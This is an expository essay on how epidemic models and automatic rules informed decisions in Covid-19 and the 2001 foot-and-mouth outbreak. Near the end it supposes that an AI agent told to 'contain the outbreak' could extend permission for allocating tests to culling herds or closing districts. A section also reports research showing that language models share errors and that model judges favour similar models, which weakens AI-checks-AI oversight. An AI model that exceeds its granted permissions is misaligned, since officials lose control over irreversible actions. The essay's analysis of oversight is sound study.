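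Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who had co-founded Codecheck, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific studies, tested the released version. According to the University of Cambridge, his results were identical to those that Ferguson got from the same version, and mostly within 5% of the figures in Report 9. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the remaining differences: the rewritten program gave exactly repeatable results, it used slightly different population files, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. Relying on one run of a random simulation was poor practice, but it did little harm here, since a 5% error is equivalent to about five hours of growth if infections double every three days.

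Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he finished about eleven weeks after Report 9 appeared. He also ran the rewritten code, so he would not have noticed any faulty equation the programmers had carried over from the original.

A group at Edinburgh reproduced Report 9's predictions and also found, in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if Imperial had assumed a higher R₀. One input was therefore wrong in a program that was otherwise roughly right. SPI-M-O had discovered much the same thing on 20 March 2020, when it saw the estimate of a 3-day doubling time, which two teams had produced without needing to see Imperial's code. The Edinburgh work did support Report 9's main conclusion. According to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, none of the mitigation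 strategies brought predicted deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme.

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, tested how much CovidSim's inputs affected its results. Of the 940 inputs, the results were most sensitive to 19, and the model could amplify uncertainty about these by up to 300%. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three inputs accounted for half of the variation in the results: the disease's latency period, how long infected people took to isolate, and how well social distancing worked. The last two depend on how people behave and on what the government asks of them.

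Edeling and colleagues also found that the model matched the observed data poorly. The Edinburgh group got a closer match, but it could pick a better R₀ because it already knew how the epidemic had gone. In March 2020, officials had only a range of plausible inputs. If they had known which three mattered most, they would have known what to measure first, but Edeling's study did not appear until February 2021.

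A code review also covers only the version reviewed. In late 2020 Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O with Medley, helped produce a very simple spreadsheet model to give officials a feel for how epidemics grow. She had academic modellers review it. The Treasury then changed the code without sending it back for review, according to her witness statement, McLean (2023). She had no confidence in the changes because the Treasury had already missed "very substantial flaws" that she found in a different model of its own.

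### Comparing models

At first, SPI-M-O relied heavily on Imperial, simply because Imperial had produced the earliest models. McLean thought the committee's advice improved greatly once three or four groups were working on the same questions. The committee could be more confident when the groups' results agreed, and could look for the assumption responsible when they didn't. A statement of 4 May 2020 on relaxing social distancing put graphs from Imperial, the London School, Bristol and Warwick on a single page and explained where they differed.

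Modelling groups sent their papers to McLean by Tuesday evening, and she read them overnight. The committee met on Wednesday and criticised the papers, following a motto Medley had encouraged, "tell me why I'm wrong". The secretariat drafted a statement, the two chairs approved it, and Whitty and Vallance had it by six o'clock on Thursday morning, in time for that day's SAGE meeting. McLean put the delay at a day and a half at most, which was long enough to question a result but hardly long enough to read the program that had produced it.

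Comparison can't reveal a mistake that every group has made. The groups worked with "largely the same data", as McLean put it, and in December 2021 both of the groups modelling Omicron used Delta's generation time. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of n models makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of the models then has an error variance of

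σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If the models' errors are independent, averaging three models cuts the variance to a third of a single model's. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging three cuts it only to 73%, and no number of models can bring it below 60%. Ten more groups using Delta's generation time would have made SPI-M-O more confident without correcting the error caused by that assumption.

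Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller who sat on the committee, told the Inquiry that people from Imperial and the London School dominated the committee. According to Hallett, he thought a broader group would have given more robust advice from the outset. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". McLean, however, described a committee that included three large groups that would normally have been competitors, many smaller ones, and a good share of the country's experts in the field. Both descriptions can be true, because a committee can have many members and still depend on two groups for most of its models, especially when only large teams can produce results in days.

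In *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials from 12 countries and Hong Kong, and found four ways of organising modelling for policy.

| Arrangement | Where | Could modellers check one another's results? |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Hong Kong, Japan, Peru; France at first; Australia for scenarios | No |
| Small teams working as one | South Africa | No, they had to divide the questions between them |
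| Several teams with their own models, led by a committee | Canada, Colombia, Kenya, New Zealand, UK; France later; Australia for forecasts | Yes |
| Separate teams reporting to government | South Korea, Uganda | No, they did not confer, and non-modellers combined the results |

Hadley and colleagues asked interviewees about their biggest mistake, and one answer was relying on a single model. The study reports the impressions of only about two people per country, so it can't show which arrangement led to better decisions, and it doesn't identify a best one. But it suggests that having several models isn't enough. The teams in South Korea and Uganda were more independent of one another than Britain's, but they had no meeting where modellers could ask why two results differed.

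### Objections from other disciplines

SAGE was supposed to expose the modellers to people who thought differently. McLean recalled that clinicians and statisticians there were perfectly able to challenge a model, and that behavioural scientists came to SPI-M-O's meetings to ask questions. But much of this challenge depended on individuals. Hallett was concerned that modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again "somewhat siloed" during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

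Concerns about care homes were right but at first had little effect on the models. SAGE discussed the difficulty of social distancing in care homes on 3 March 2020, and a week later it advised that care homes needed special consideration. McLean expected trouble because respiratory infections spread quickly in closed institutions and the residents were old. But the main models grouped people by age, not by whether they lived in a care home, and there was little data for modelling care homes separately. On 20 April SPI-M-O wrote that it could not rule out outbreaks in nearly 90% of care homes, but called any such estimate highly speculative. Imperial added a separate compartment for care homes to its main model in May. Comparing the earlier models with one another would not have revealed the gap, because they shared it.

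Economists could have challenged the epidemiologists, and behavioural scientists could have challenged both. The Treasury could not predict how people would behave, yet Hallett notes that it never used SPI-B, the group of behavioural scientists that advised SAGE. Other countries did somewhat better. According to Hadley and colleagues, modellers in New Zealand worked with the government on the trade-offs of isolation policy and informally linked their health models to the economic models of the country's Treasury. Hadley and colleagues did not assess how good these collaborations were.

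### Questions from ministers

British ministers questioned their advisers. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary in 2020, said that Whitty and Vallance were "constantly peppered" with questions, according to the closing statement of the Office of the Chief Medical Officer. It is less clear how much ministers had read beforehand, since the same document cites Johnson's evidence that he looked at SAGE's minutes only from time to time.

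Doubts about scientific advice did not always change decisions. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told MPs in 2021 that he had suspected early on that people without symptoms could spread the virus. He did not overrule what he saw as decades of scientific consensus because he had no hard evidence against it, and he later regretted this. He could have asked what the government would do differently if he was right, and what the downsides would be of acting before anyone was sure.

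On 20 September 2020, when cases were rising again, Johnson went outside the official system and asked five scientists whether the government should intervene and how. According to McLean, one of the five, she and Edmunds argued for a lockdown, though she wanted schools to stay open. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, also told Johnson to intervene, and said it was a myth that Sweden had done nothing. Sunetra Gupta of Oxford suggested protecting the vulnerable while people at low risk built up immunity. Carl Heneghan, also of Oxford, expected more deaths but thought Covid-19 was killing fewer people than influenza and pneumonia. The next day SAGE advised the government to consider a circuit breaker immediately. Johnson did not order one, and England's second lockdown began more than six weeks later.

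The meeting gave Johnson a wider range of opinion than SAGE's minutes did, but no way to tell who was right. Gupta and Heneghan complained about the format. McLean thought they had made several false claims, including that most people were already immune. A prime minister can't settle an immunology dispute in a meeting, but he can ask each side what should already be happening in the country if its view is correct. If a large majority had been immune, infections should have been falling, but R had been above 1 since late August.

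### The argument over consensus

SAGE then gave ministers one agreed statement. Hallett traces the practice to Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended in July 2010 that governments receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty described the result as a central view, with an indication of the spread of opinion where necessary. McLean said this was not the same as a compromise.

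Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, gave the best argument for giving ministers a single agreed statement. He argued that a prime minister presented with several opinions would ask which one to listen to, and the government would end up following one person's view instead of one that many experts had tested. Worse, ministers might choose the scientist whose opinion suited their politics, as the Office of the Chief Medical Officer warned. A single statement is also quick to read. Medley thought that agreeing on one delayed the advice by at most two days, and Hallett judged that recording every variant of opinion would have taken much longer.

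Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought the system put too much emphasis on agreement, because a single view leaves ministers with too few options and so steers policy. He also said that minority opinions did not always reach ministers. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion in person, and that officials from several departments had observed SAGE's debates. Hallett pointed out that the briefings helped only those who were present, and that it was unclear whether the observers felt able to correct the minutes.

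McLean did not think that SAGE was unanimous in the weeks before the first lockdown. She thought the minutes were accurate and sufficiently detailed, and could not remember disagreeing with them, but someone who read only the minutes would have had trouble working out who disagreed about what. Pressure to agree could also discourage dissent before anything reached SAGE, as when Steven Riley hesitated to send SPI-M-O his paper on suppression.

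In October 2021 two House of Commons committees published *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*. They concluded that the agreement between ministers and their scientific advisers in early 2020 suggested a degree of groupthink, which had made Britain less open to other countries' approaches. McLean denied that there was groupthink on SPI-M-O, arguing that scientists make their careers by disagreeing and that its younger members were energetic critics. But she accepted that both SPI-M-O and SAGE would have benefited from more international perspectives, which was close to the MPs' criticism.

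One of her own emails supports the MPs. On 18 April 2020 she asked Medley whether they should challenge the view that Britain could not eliminate the virus, as Australia was then trying to do. Nobody on the committee believed elimination was possible in Britain, but she saw some value in checking even the assumptions that seemed obvious. The committee had too much other work and never made the check. She has no doubt that it would have confirmed the assumption, and she may be right, but a group prone to groupthink would be equally sure.

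Dissenters also risk offending their colleagues. On 16 October 2020 Woolhouse emailed McLean to warn that SPI-M-O would undermine its own advice if its projections knowingly exaggerated the threat. She found the suggestion offensive, thought he was treating a scenario as a prediction, and asked him to be more moderate. She later pointed out that the scenario was not absurd, since 1,237 people died on one day the following January. But the row over the chart televised on 31 October, two weeks after his email, did much of the damage he had predicted. If an experienced colleague could read a scenario as a prediction, the public was likely to do so too.

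Consensus works better for estimates than for options. If four groups put R between 1.1 and 1.4, a minister loses little by hearing only the combined range. But if one scientist out of twenty thinks a completely different strategy is possible, averaging that opinion with the others removes it. Hallett judged the consensus system effective on balance, but wanted the minutes to include the group's level of confidence, the reasons for its uncertainty and a menu of options. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have labelled its conclusions as high or low confidence from the start. A short note of the main dissent would take an hour, not days. It could leave out names, which would address the Chief Medical Officer's concern that scientists need a safe space to try out unpopular ideas.

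### Opening the advice to outsiders

SAGE's minutes stayed secret until 29 May 2020 because the government normally released them only after an emergency had ended. It published a first set of papers on 20 March and, on 4 May, the names of participants who had consented. Vallance, who had pressed for publication, later said that all of this should have been public from the start.

David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded that spring by setting up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who gave their advice in public. Susan Michie of University College London told the Inquiry that the group was set up mainly because of the secrecy around the official committee. In July 2020 the group called on the government to aim for zero Covid, the kind of strategy that SPI-M-O had not had time to examine in April. The group could tell the public about an excluded option, but the government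 had no duty to reply. Having a second body called SAGE also can't have helped people tell official advice from criticism of it.

Publication also exposed scientists to abuse. Whitty needed police protection for nine months, and Van-Tam's family received death threats. Hallett feared that such treatment would discourage people from advising in the next emergency, which would leave the committees with even fewer dissenters.

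She made five formal recommendations on expert advice. She recommended appointing an independent chief medical officer for Northern Ireland and giving the devolved governments places at SAGE from the start of an emergency. She also recommended keeping a register of experts with open calls for applicants, routinely publishing scientific, economic and social advice, and giving advisers proper terms, including pay, support and help with security.

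The Cabinet Office published the UK government's response on 25 March 2026. It broadly accepted the recommendations that applied to it, but some of the commitments are weak:

- **Register:** The Government Office for Science already has a register and will revise how it selects experts during 2026. Open calls are only a "longer-term ambition".
- **Publication:** In future emergencies, SAGE's papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate", and officials will try to publish as soon as they practicably can. Ministers may still hold advice back if they think that releasing it could cause harm.
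- **Support:** Officials will update advisers' terms by 2027 and write guidance on when to compensate their employers.

The government's response makes no specific promise to publish economic advice, although the failure to publish it was the larger gap during Covid-19. Hallett's suggestions about confidence levels and options were not formal recommendations, and the government sent them to policy teams along with her other findings.

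### When AI systems agree

AI could make some of these checks much faster. An AI system with access to the code could have rerun CovidSim and varied its main inputs before the lockdown decision, which took human researchers months. An official who doubts one system's advice can also consult a second and a third within minutes, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

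Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether hospitals will run out of beds this month, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases and all three are right in 72.9%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times. Now suppose a shared flaw, such as the same misleading study in their training data, makes all three wrong together in 6% of cases, and their other errors are independent. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now wrong about once in 15 times, or 7%, which is only slightly better than the 10% for a single system.

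Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a government that buys the three best systems may get less independence than it expects.

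*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models marking other models' answers favoured those similar to themselves. Both findings are a problem for anyone using one AI system to check another. Some of the overlap may be harmless, because tests contain wrong answer keys and good models will be marked wrong on the same questions. The results also come from exam questions, which are very different from epidemic policy.

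AI models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, and most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Officials who ask several AI systems for options may likewise get the same few from each.

An independent check therefore needs different evidence. Using a different brand of AI is not enough, particularly as two products may run on the same base model. The Manchester group's check was useful because it used Italian hospital figures, which would not have risen just because more people were being tested. A simple calculation by hand can also provide an independent check. On 15 March 2020 McLean estimated the likely number of deaths using little more than the fatality rate, the doubling time and the size of the population, and sent the result to Vallance.

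The second system should not receive the first one's answer, and a different person should write its question, because two systems given the same instructions may leave out the same option. A subject expert then has to find out why the answers differ, as SPI-M-O did on Wednesdays. Officials should repeat the check whenever a developer updates either system, to avoid the problem the Treasury had with its altered spreadsheet.

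They can also measure directly whether the two systems make independent errors, by testing both on questions from past outbreaks whose answers they could not have seen in training. If each gets 90 out of 100 right and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one question. If both are wrong on eight, the second system adds very little as a check on the first.

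## Rules and algorithms that acted on their own

The models discussed so far informed decisions that people then made one at a time. Governments and hospitals have sometimes gone further and let a predetermined rule or an algorithm decide each case. In Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, a rule determined which farms had their animals culled. During Covid-19, a German law imposed curfews wherever reported cases crossed a threshold, a learning system called Eva selected travellers for testing at the Greek border, and a formula ranked Stanford's hospital staff for vaccination. Only Eva would usually be called AI, but all four cases help show which decisions can safely be made without a person judging each one.

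### The cull of neighbouring farms

Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. Officials confirmed it at an Essex abattoir on 20 February 2001, when at least 57 farms were already infected, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The traditional response is to ban livestock movements, kill infected herds and trace the animals they have been in contact with. By 12 March the agriculture ministry's modellers thought about two-thirds of infected farms might be undetected at any given time, and that these measures would not control the epidemic.

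The next day the ministry began sending its data to researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College, whose team included Neil Ferguson. On 21 March epidemiologists warned of a worst case of about 1,000 newly infected farms a day by mid-May. Eight days later, as the data improved, they cut that figure to about 400. Their analyses showed that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17% chance of catching the disease later. If slaughter teams quickly cleared both the infected farms and those around them, the epidemic might be two-thirds smaller.

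On 23 March the government adopted what became known as the 24/48 rule. Teams were to kill susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on contiguous (neighbouring) farms within 48 hours of confirmation. The targets took effect on 27 March.

Ministers ordered the cull and the models were used only as advice, although Private Eye (2001) headed its chapter on these days "The Computer Takes Over". The rule had a higher delegation level than the models. On each farm it worked as "act unless stopped", because a healthy-looking herd was culled if a neighbouring farm was infected, unless somebody made an exception.

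Nobody has fully explained how ministers arrived at the rule. Iain Anderson, who led the official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, called decision-making that month "haphazard and messy" in its report, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002). The government's scientific advisory group first met 35 days into the crisis, after ministers had made the decision. Anderson later admitted that he could not find a clear account of how the contiguous cull emerged, as Farmers Weekly reported in *Broad backing, but key questions unanswered*.

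### Vets' discretion

The law allowed vets to spare a herd if they judged that it had not been exposed to the virus. In practice, the policy was to presume that neighbouring herds had been exposed, and some vets complained that it didn't let them take enough account of hills, distance or careful hygiene. Farmers could ask the local disease control centre to reconsider, and about a fifth of those affected in Devon did. On 24 April, the official running operations from Exeter warned the ministry that people increasingly saw the policy as impossible to apply. Across the country, teams never culled the animals on a seventh of the designated neighbouring farms.

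A rigid rule was practical because vets didn't have time to visit and assess every farm. By 20 March the ministry needed to patrol 8,365 premises near infected farms, but it had too few vets and abandoned patrols in Cumbria altogether. The number of available vets rose from just over 300 in late February to about 1,600 in May. From 26 April vets could spare cattle and some rare sheep after assessing exposure and hygiene on the farm.

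Alex Donaldson of the Institute for Animal Health, a member of the scientific advisory group, argued for treating sheep and cattle differently. Sheep often show few signs of the disease, so inspecting an exposed flock reveals little, and he thought culling was justified for that reason. Cattle show obvious signs, so vets could watch a herd closely and kill it only if it fell ill.

Events after the easing support him to some extent. *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull* (Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues, 2004) studied Cumbria from May to September and found that vets, through their assessments, had identified and removed the animals at risk of direct infection. However, the epidemic was much smaller by then, and some of the researchers were critics of the automatic cull.

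Evidence from other parts of Britain doesn't settle the question. Wales allowed local assessment from the start because its rural affairs minister insisted on it, and officials controlled the outbreak in Anglesey quite quickly. Officials also controlled the outbreak quite quickly in Dumfries and Galloway, where they carried out the culls more completely than in England.

### Had the epidemic already turned?

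Teams killed more than four million animals to control the disease, about 1.2 million of them on neighbouring farms. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* puts the number of infected farms at 2,026 and the number culled pre-emptively, for any reason, at 8,570. Laboratories had results from only 5% of the neighbouring farms. They found the virus on 30% of those, but the share across all neighbouring farms was probably lower, because vets were more likely to take samples from animals that looked ill.

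The cull was meant to kill herds before they became infectious, so negative tests don't show that it failed. It has to be judged by how many farms would have been infected without it. Confirmed cases peaked on 30 March and then fell, at first faster than Imperial had predicted. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that the cull had helped bring the disease under control even though teams had carried it out imperfectly. They had cleared only 45% of neighbouring farms within 48 hours of the first report.

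The cull is unlikely to have caused the peak, because the rule took effect only three days earlier. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison of foot-and-mouth with Covid-19, notes that no measure shows results for at least one incubation period. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues concluded that traditional methods had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. At a debate held by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), one speaker said that instructions for the cull had reached disease control centres eight days after the peak. The speaker was presumably dating the peak by when farms caught the disease rather than when officials confirmed it.

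The cull could still have shortened the epidemic after the peak. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) simulated the outbreak in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* and found that fewer farms lost livestock when neighbouring farms were culled. The best national policy in their model was to cull every neighbouring farm. Mark Woolhouse, a co-author, had advised the government in 2001, as had Donaldson, so people involved in the original argument wrote the evidence on both sides.

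The date of the turn matters because culling neighbouring farms saves farms overall only while R is high enough. Suppose teams cull 100 such farms, of which 17 would otherwise have caught the disease. If each infected farm infects R others and R is below 1, one infection leads to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infected farms in total. Without the cull, the disease would therefore infect 17/(1 − R) farms. At an R of 0.9 that is 170, so the cull saves farms. At 0.5 it is only 34, and the cull destroys nearly three times as many farms as the disease would have. The losses are equal when R is about 0.83.

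This assumes that R stays constant and that teams always arrive before a neighbour becomes infectious. The 17% would also change, because faster slaughter on infected farms gives the virus less time to reach the neighbours. Even so, the calculation shows that a rule can be right while an epidemic is growing and wrong a few weeks later. The 24/48 rule had no mechanism for adjusting as R fell, and officials took a month to relax it.

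The models were also better at describing regions than farms. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that simulations with one of the main models matched the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the infected farms. Chance explains part of that, since no model could predict exactly which farms a virus will reach. But the cull killed individual herds on the basis of an average risk, and a vet on the farm could sometimes tell that a particular herd's risk was much lower.

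Few errors surfaced during the cull, because teams rarely tested neighbouring herds and, once a herd had been killed, no one could tell whether it would have fallen ill. Officials learned more from farmers' resistance. The dispute over legality continued afterwards in the House of Lords, where one peer argued that most of the animals killed under the policy could not have been exposed to the virus, so the government had lacked the power to kill them (Hansard, 2002). Ministers cited two court cases in their favour but also introduced a bill to widen their powers.

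### Germany's emergency brake

In early 2021 Germany's chancellor and the leaders of its 16 states kept agreeing on restrictions that the states then applied differently. Parliament responded with a law known as the federal emergency brake, which took effect on 23 April 2021. It used the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections reported per 100,000 people over the past week.

If incidence stayed above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions started two days later. People had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., except for reasons such as work or a medical emergency, and a household could meet only one person from outside it. Schools had a separate threshold of 165, according to DW. The restrictions ended two days after incidence had been below 100 for five working days in a row. The law expired on 30 June.

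A district whose incidence passed 100 on Monday and stayed there would therefore be under curfew on Friday. If cases were doubling every two weeks, incidence would rise by about 22% over those four days. That modest rise was acceptable because the wait kept a one-day jump caused by late reporting from triggering a curfew. Ending the restrictions took longer than starting them, which prevented a district near the threshold from switching back and forth every few days.

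The brake's measures took effect without any official's approval. Local authorities had to announce the dates, interpret the exceptions and enforce the rules, but they could not waive the curfew for their district. States could make the rules stricter but not looser. The federal government could create exemptions, and on 8 May it did so for people who had been vaccinated or had recovered. Everyone else had to go to court to seek relief.

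Many people challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The complainants backed by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, included members of parliament from several parties. In May 2021 the court refused to suspend the curfew while it considered the case, and in November it upheld the law. Its decision, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), accepted that parliament could tie restrictions automatically to incidence, because incidence gave the earliest warning of rising infections and anybody could look it up. Officials still applied and enforced the rules, and ordinary courts could still decide whether a restriction applied to a particular person.

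The court judged whether parliament's expectations had been reasonable in April 2021, not whether the brake had worked. Infections fell below the threshold in the complainants' districts before the law expired, but so much else changed that spring that the fall is weak evidence of the curfew's effect. The judges also warned that the longer a measure lasts, the less a government can rely on an uncertain forecast if it could have found better evidence in the meantime. They did not have to apply this limit to the brake because it had lasted only ten weeks.

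The rule's short duration also had a drawback. By late November 2021, five months after it expired, some regions had an incidence above 1,000 and politicians were hesitating over what to do, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a survey of pandemic law. But Parliament could not simply have left the automatic rule running, because its threshold of 100 no longer indicated the same danger. Only 6.9% of Germans were fully vaccinated when the rule began. By November many more were, so the same incidence meant fewer patients in hospital.

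### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer tests than arriving travellers. From August to the start of November, the tests were allocated by Eva, a reinforcement learning system that used the results of earlier choices to improve later ones. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with Greek officials and described it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2021).

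Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with details such as their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva sorted them into groups and estimated from recent test results how many people in each group were infected. It then allocated each entry point's tests for the day. Laboratories returned the results within about two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

Sending every test to the group with the highest known infection rate is called exploiting. A system that only exploits gathers no data on the other groups. Suppose that 2,000 tests in one group have found 20 infections, a rate of 1%, while 30 tests in another have found none. Those 30 negative results are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, even though the second group looks safer. Testing more of that group is called exploring, and it is worthwhile because a surprising result would improve testing decisions on later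 days.

Eva gave each group a score that combined its estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it. The score for a little-known group started high and fell as results came in, unless those results showed infections. Eva also had to account for tests still at the laboratory, or it would have kept sending tests to the same little-known group for two days, until the first results came back.

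Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published figures for cases, deaths or positive tests would have. Those figures turned out to be poor guides to how many arriving travellers were infected.

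These are the developers' own estimates, and nobody ran random testing alongside Eva for comparison. But they have a better basis than the estimates for the foot-and-mouth cull. Because Eva kept testing some travellers from groups that looked safe, the team had data on those groups and could calculate what a random sample would have found. This exploration helped people evaluate the system as well as improve its choices.

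Eva chose which travellers to test without anybody approving each choice. For the harsher measure of requiring all travellers from a country to show a negative test before departure, it only made recommendations, and the Greek authorities decided. An unnecessary swab takes a few minutes of a traveller's time, but a new entry requirement can disrupt thousands of holidays, so it made sense to leave that decision to officials.

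### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford's hospitals received their first Covid vaccines in December 2020 and assigned seven of the first 5,000 doses to residents, qualified doctors still in specialist training who often treat the sickest Covid patients. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), a republished ProPublica investigation, found that higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients came first. Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors at the next stage of training), according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

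Stanford's system used no machine learning. Karen Hao, who investigated it for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that it wasn't very complex and that researchers had argued over whether to call it an algorithm. It awarded points for age and for how common Covid was in a person's job and department, among other things, but did not directly count contact with Covid patients. Residents lost points because they were young and because they rotated between departments, which left them with no fixed workplace to enter. A critic quoted by *Government Technology* described a 68-year-old radiologist who worked from home but ranked ahead of 29-year-olds in the emergency department.

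Here people did have to approve the result. Managers could see the list before anyone received a dose, and counting the names by job would have exposed the error in minutes. The chief residents complained in a letter to Stanford's leaders on Thursday night, according to KQED. They wrote that they understood somebody had found the mistake on Tuesday and that the hospital had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it that Thursday (quoted by Michigan Public, 2020). On Friday about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event to celebrate the first vaccinations. A manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work".

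Stanford's leaders apologised that day. According to PBS, the university quickly revised the plan to include residents and fellows and set up a committee to represent everyone affected. Blaming the formula made little sense, because it applied rules that people had set. If the residents were right about Tuesday, managers could have corrected it in the two days before the release.

### When automatic action was defensible

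The four cases differ in more than how much the system could do by itself:

| | Neighbouring-farm cull | Emergency brake | Eva | Stanford formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation level | Act unless stopped | Act alone | Act alone on tests; recommend on entry rules | Act after approval |
| Task | Kill all susceptible animals on farms next to infected ones | Switch a fixed set of restrictions on and off by district | Choose which travellers to test | Rank staff for the first doses |
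| Feedback | Weeks, with few culled herds tested | Weeks, mixed with other influences | About two days | Immediate, if anyone counted the list |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible | Restrictions could end, but people could not recover the lost time | Change the next day's tests | Change who gets the next doses |
| Local override | Narrow in England until 26 April; wider in Wales | Only to be stricter | Little need for single tests | Available, but apparently unused for days |

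Automatic action was most defensible when a single mistake did little lasting harm and results came back before many mistakes could accumulate. Eva met both conditions, and its narrow task also helped because everyone could agree on what a good day's testing looked like. The Stanford formula could have met both conditions too, but fast feedback helps only if someone looks at it. The hospital's approval step, which was the closest to ordinary human control, also failed.

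Letting local staff override a rule or algorithm matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Greek border staff did not need to reconsider every swab, but a vet who could see that a herd of cattle was healthy and isolated had good reason to stop its slaughter. The automatic rule was easier to defend for sheep, because inspecting them would have shown little. It was also easier to defend for cattle in late March, when there were too few vets to inspect them, than in late April.

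The emergency brake is a harder case because its effects were broad and its feedback was poor. I think it was acceptable because parliament had openly chosen the threshold, the restrictions and a date on which they would all end. Those political protections would not make a badly chosen threshold any more accurate.

An AI agent given a broad instruction such as "contain the outbreak" might do all four kinds of work in one afternoon. Permission reasonable for allocating tests would then also cover killing herds or closing a district, unless officials set a separate level of permission for each, as the Greek authorities did with Eva.

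### A case that meets only some of the conditions

On 23 February 2001 the British government banned livestock movements nationwide, three days after confirming the first case of foot-and-mouth disease. Another 62 farms are thought to have been infected in those three days, roughly doubling the total. Using a model still under development, Woolhouse estimated that an immediate ban might have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller. Officials had thought a national ban disproportionate, and even on 23 February many in the industry called it premature. In March 2002 the ministry announced that it would stop all livestock movements as soon as it confirmed the first case in any future outbreak.

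This automatic ban has a narrow task and a clear trigger, and ministers can lift it if the outbreak turns out to be small. But they get little feedback in the first days on whether the ban was necessary, because the disease may have been spreading unseen for weeks, as it had in 2001. A uniform ban also leaves no room for local judgement.

Starting the ban automatically is still defensible, because a few unnecessary days without livestock markets do far less harm than another 62 infected farms. The case for keeping it in place automatically is much weaker. Animals that can't be moved may run out of food or space, and during the 2001 outbreak more than two million were slaughtered for welfare reasons. The ministry began licensing some movements in early March, after people had assessed which were safe enough to allow.

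## What AI systems can do in an outbreak so far

Eva could only choose which travellers to test. Newer AI systems, most of them built on language models, can read thousands of news reports, write a forecasting program, or play a mayor who decides each week how far to shut down a city. Health agencies already use such systems to read and draft reports during real outbreaks. Researchers have tested AI forecasting mainly on past data, and have tried out AI policymakers only in simulated epidemics.

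### Finding outbreaks and summarising reports

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died within four days. Response teams investigated, and on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). By 26 August WHO (2026) had counted 5,815 confirmed cases and 2,788 deaths.

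Health workers in WHO's African region use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for the region, says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that 44 of its 47 countries now use EIOS. In the Congolese outbreak, staff check it every day for new signals, including in provinces the virus has not reached.

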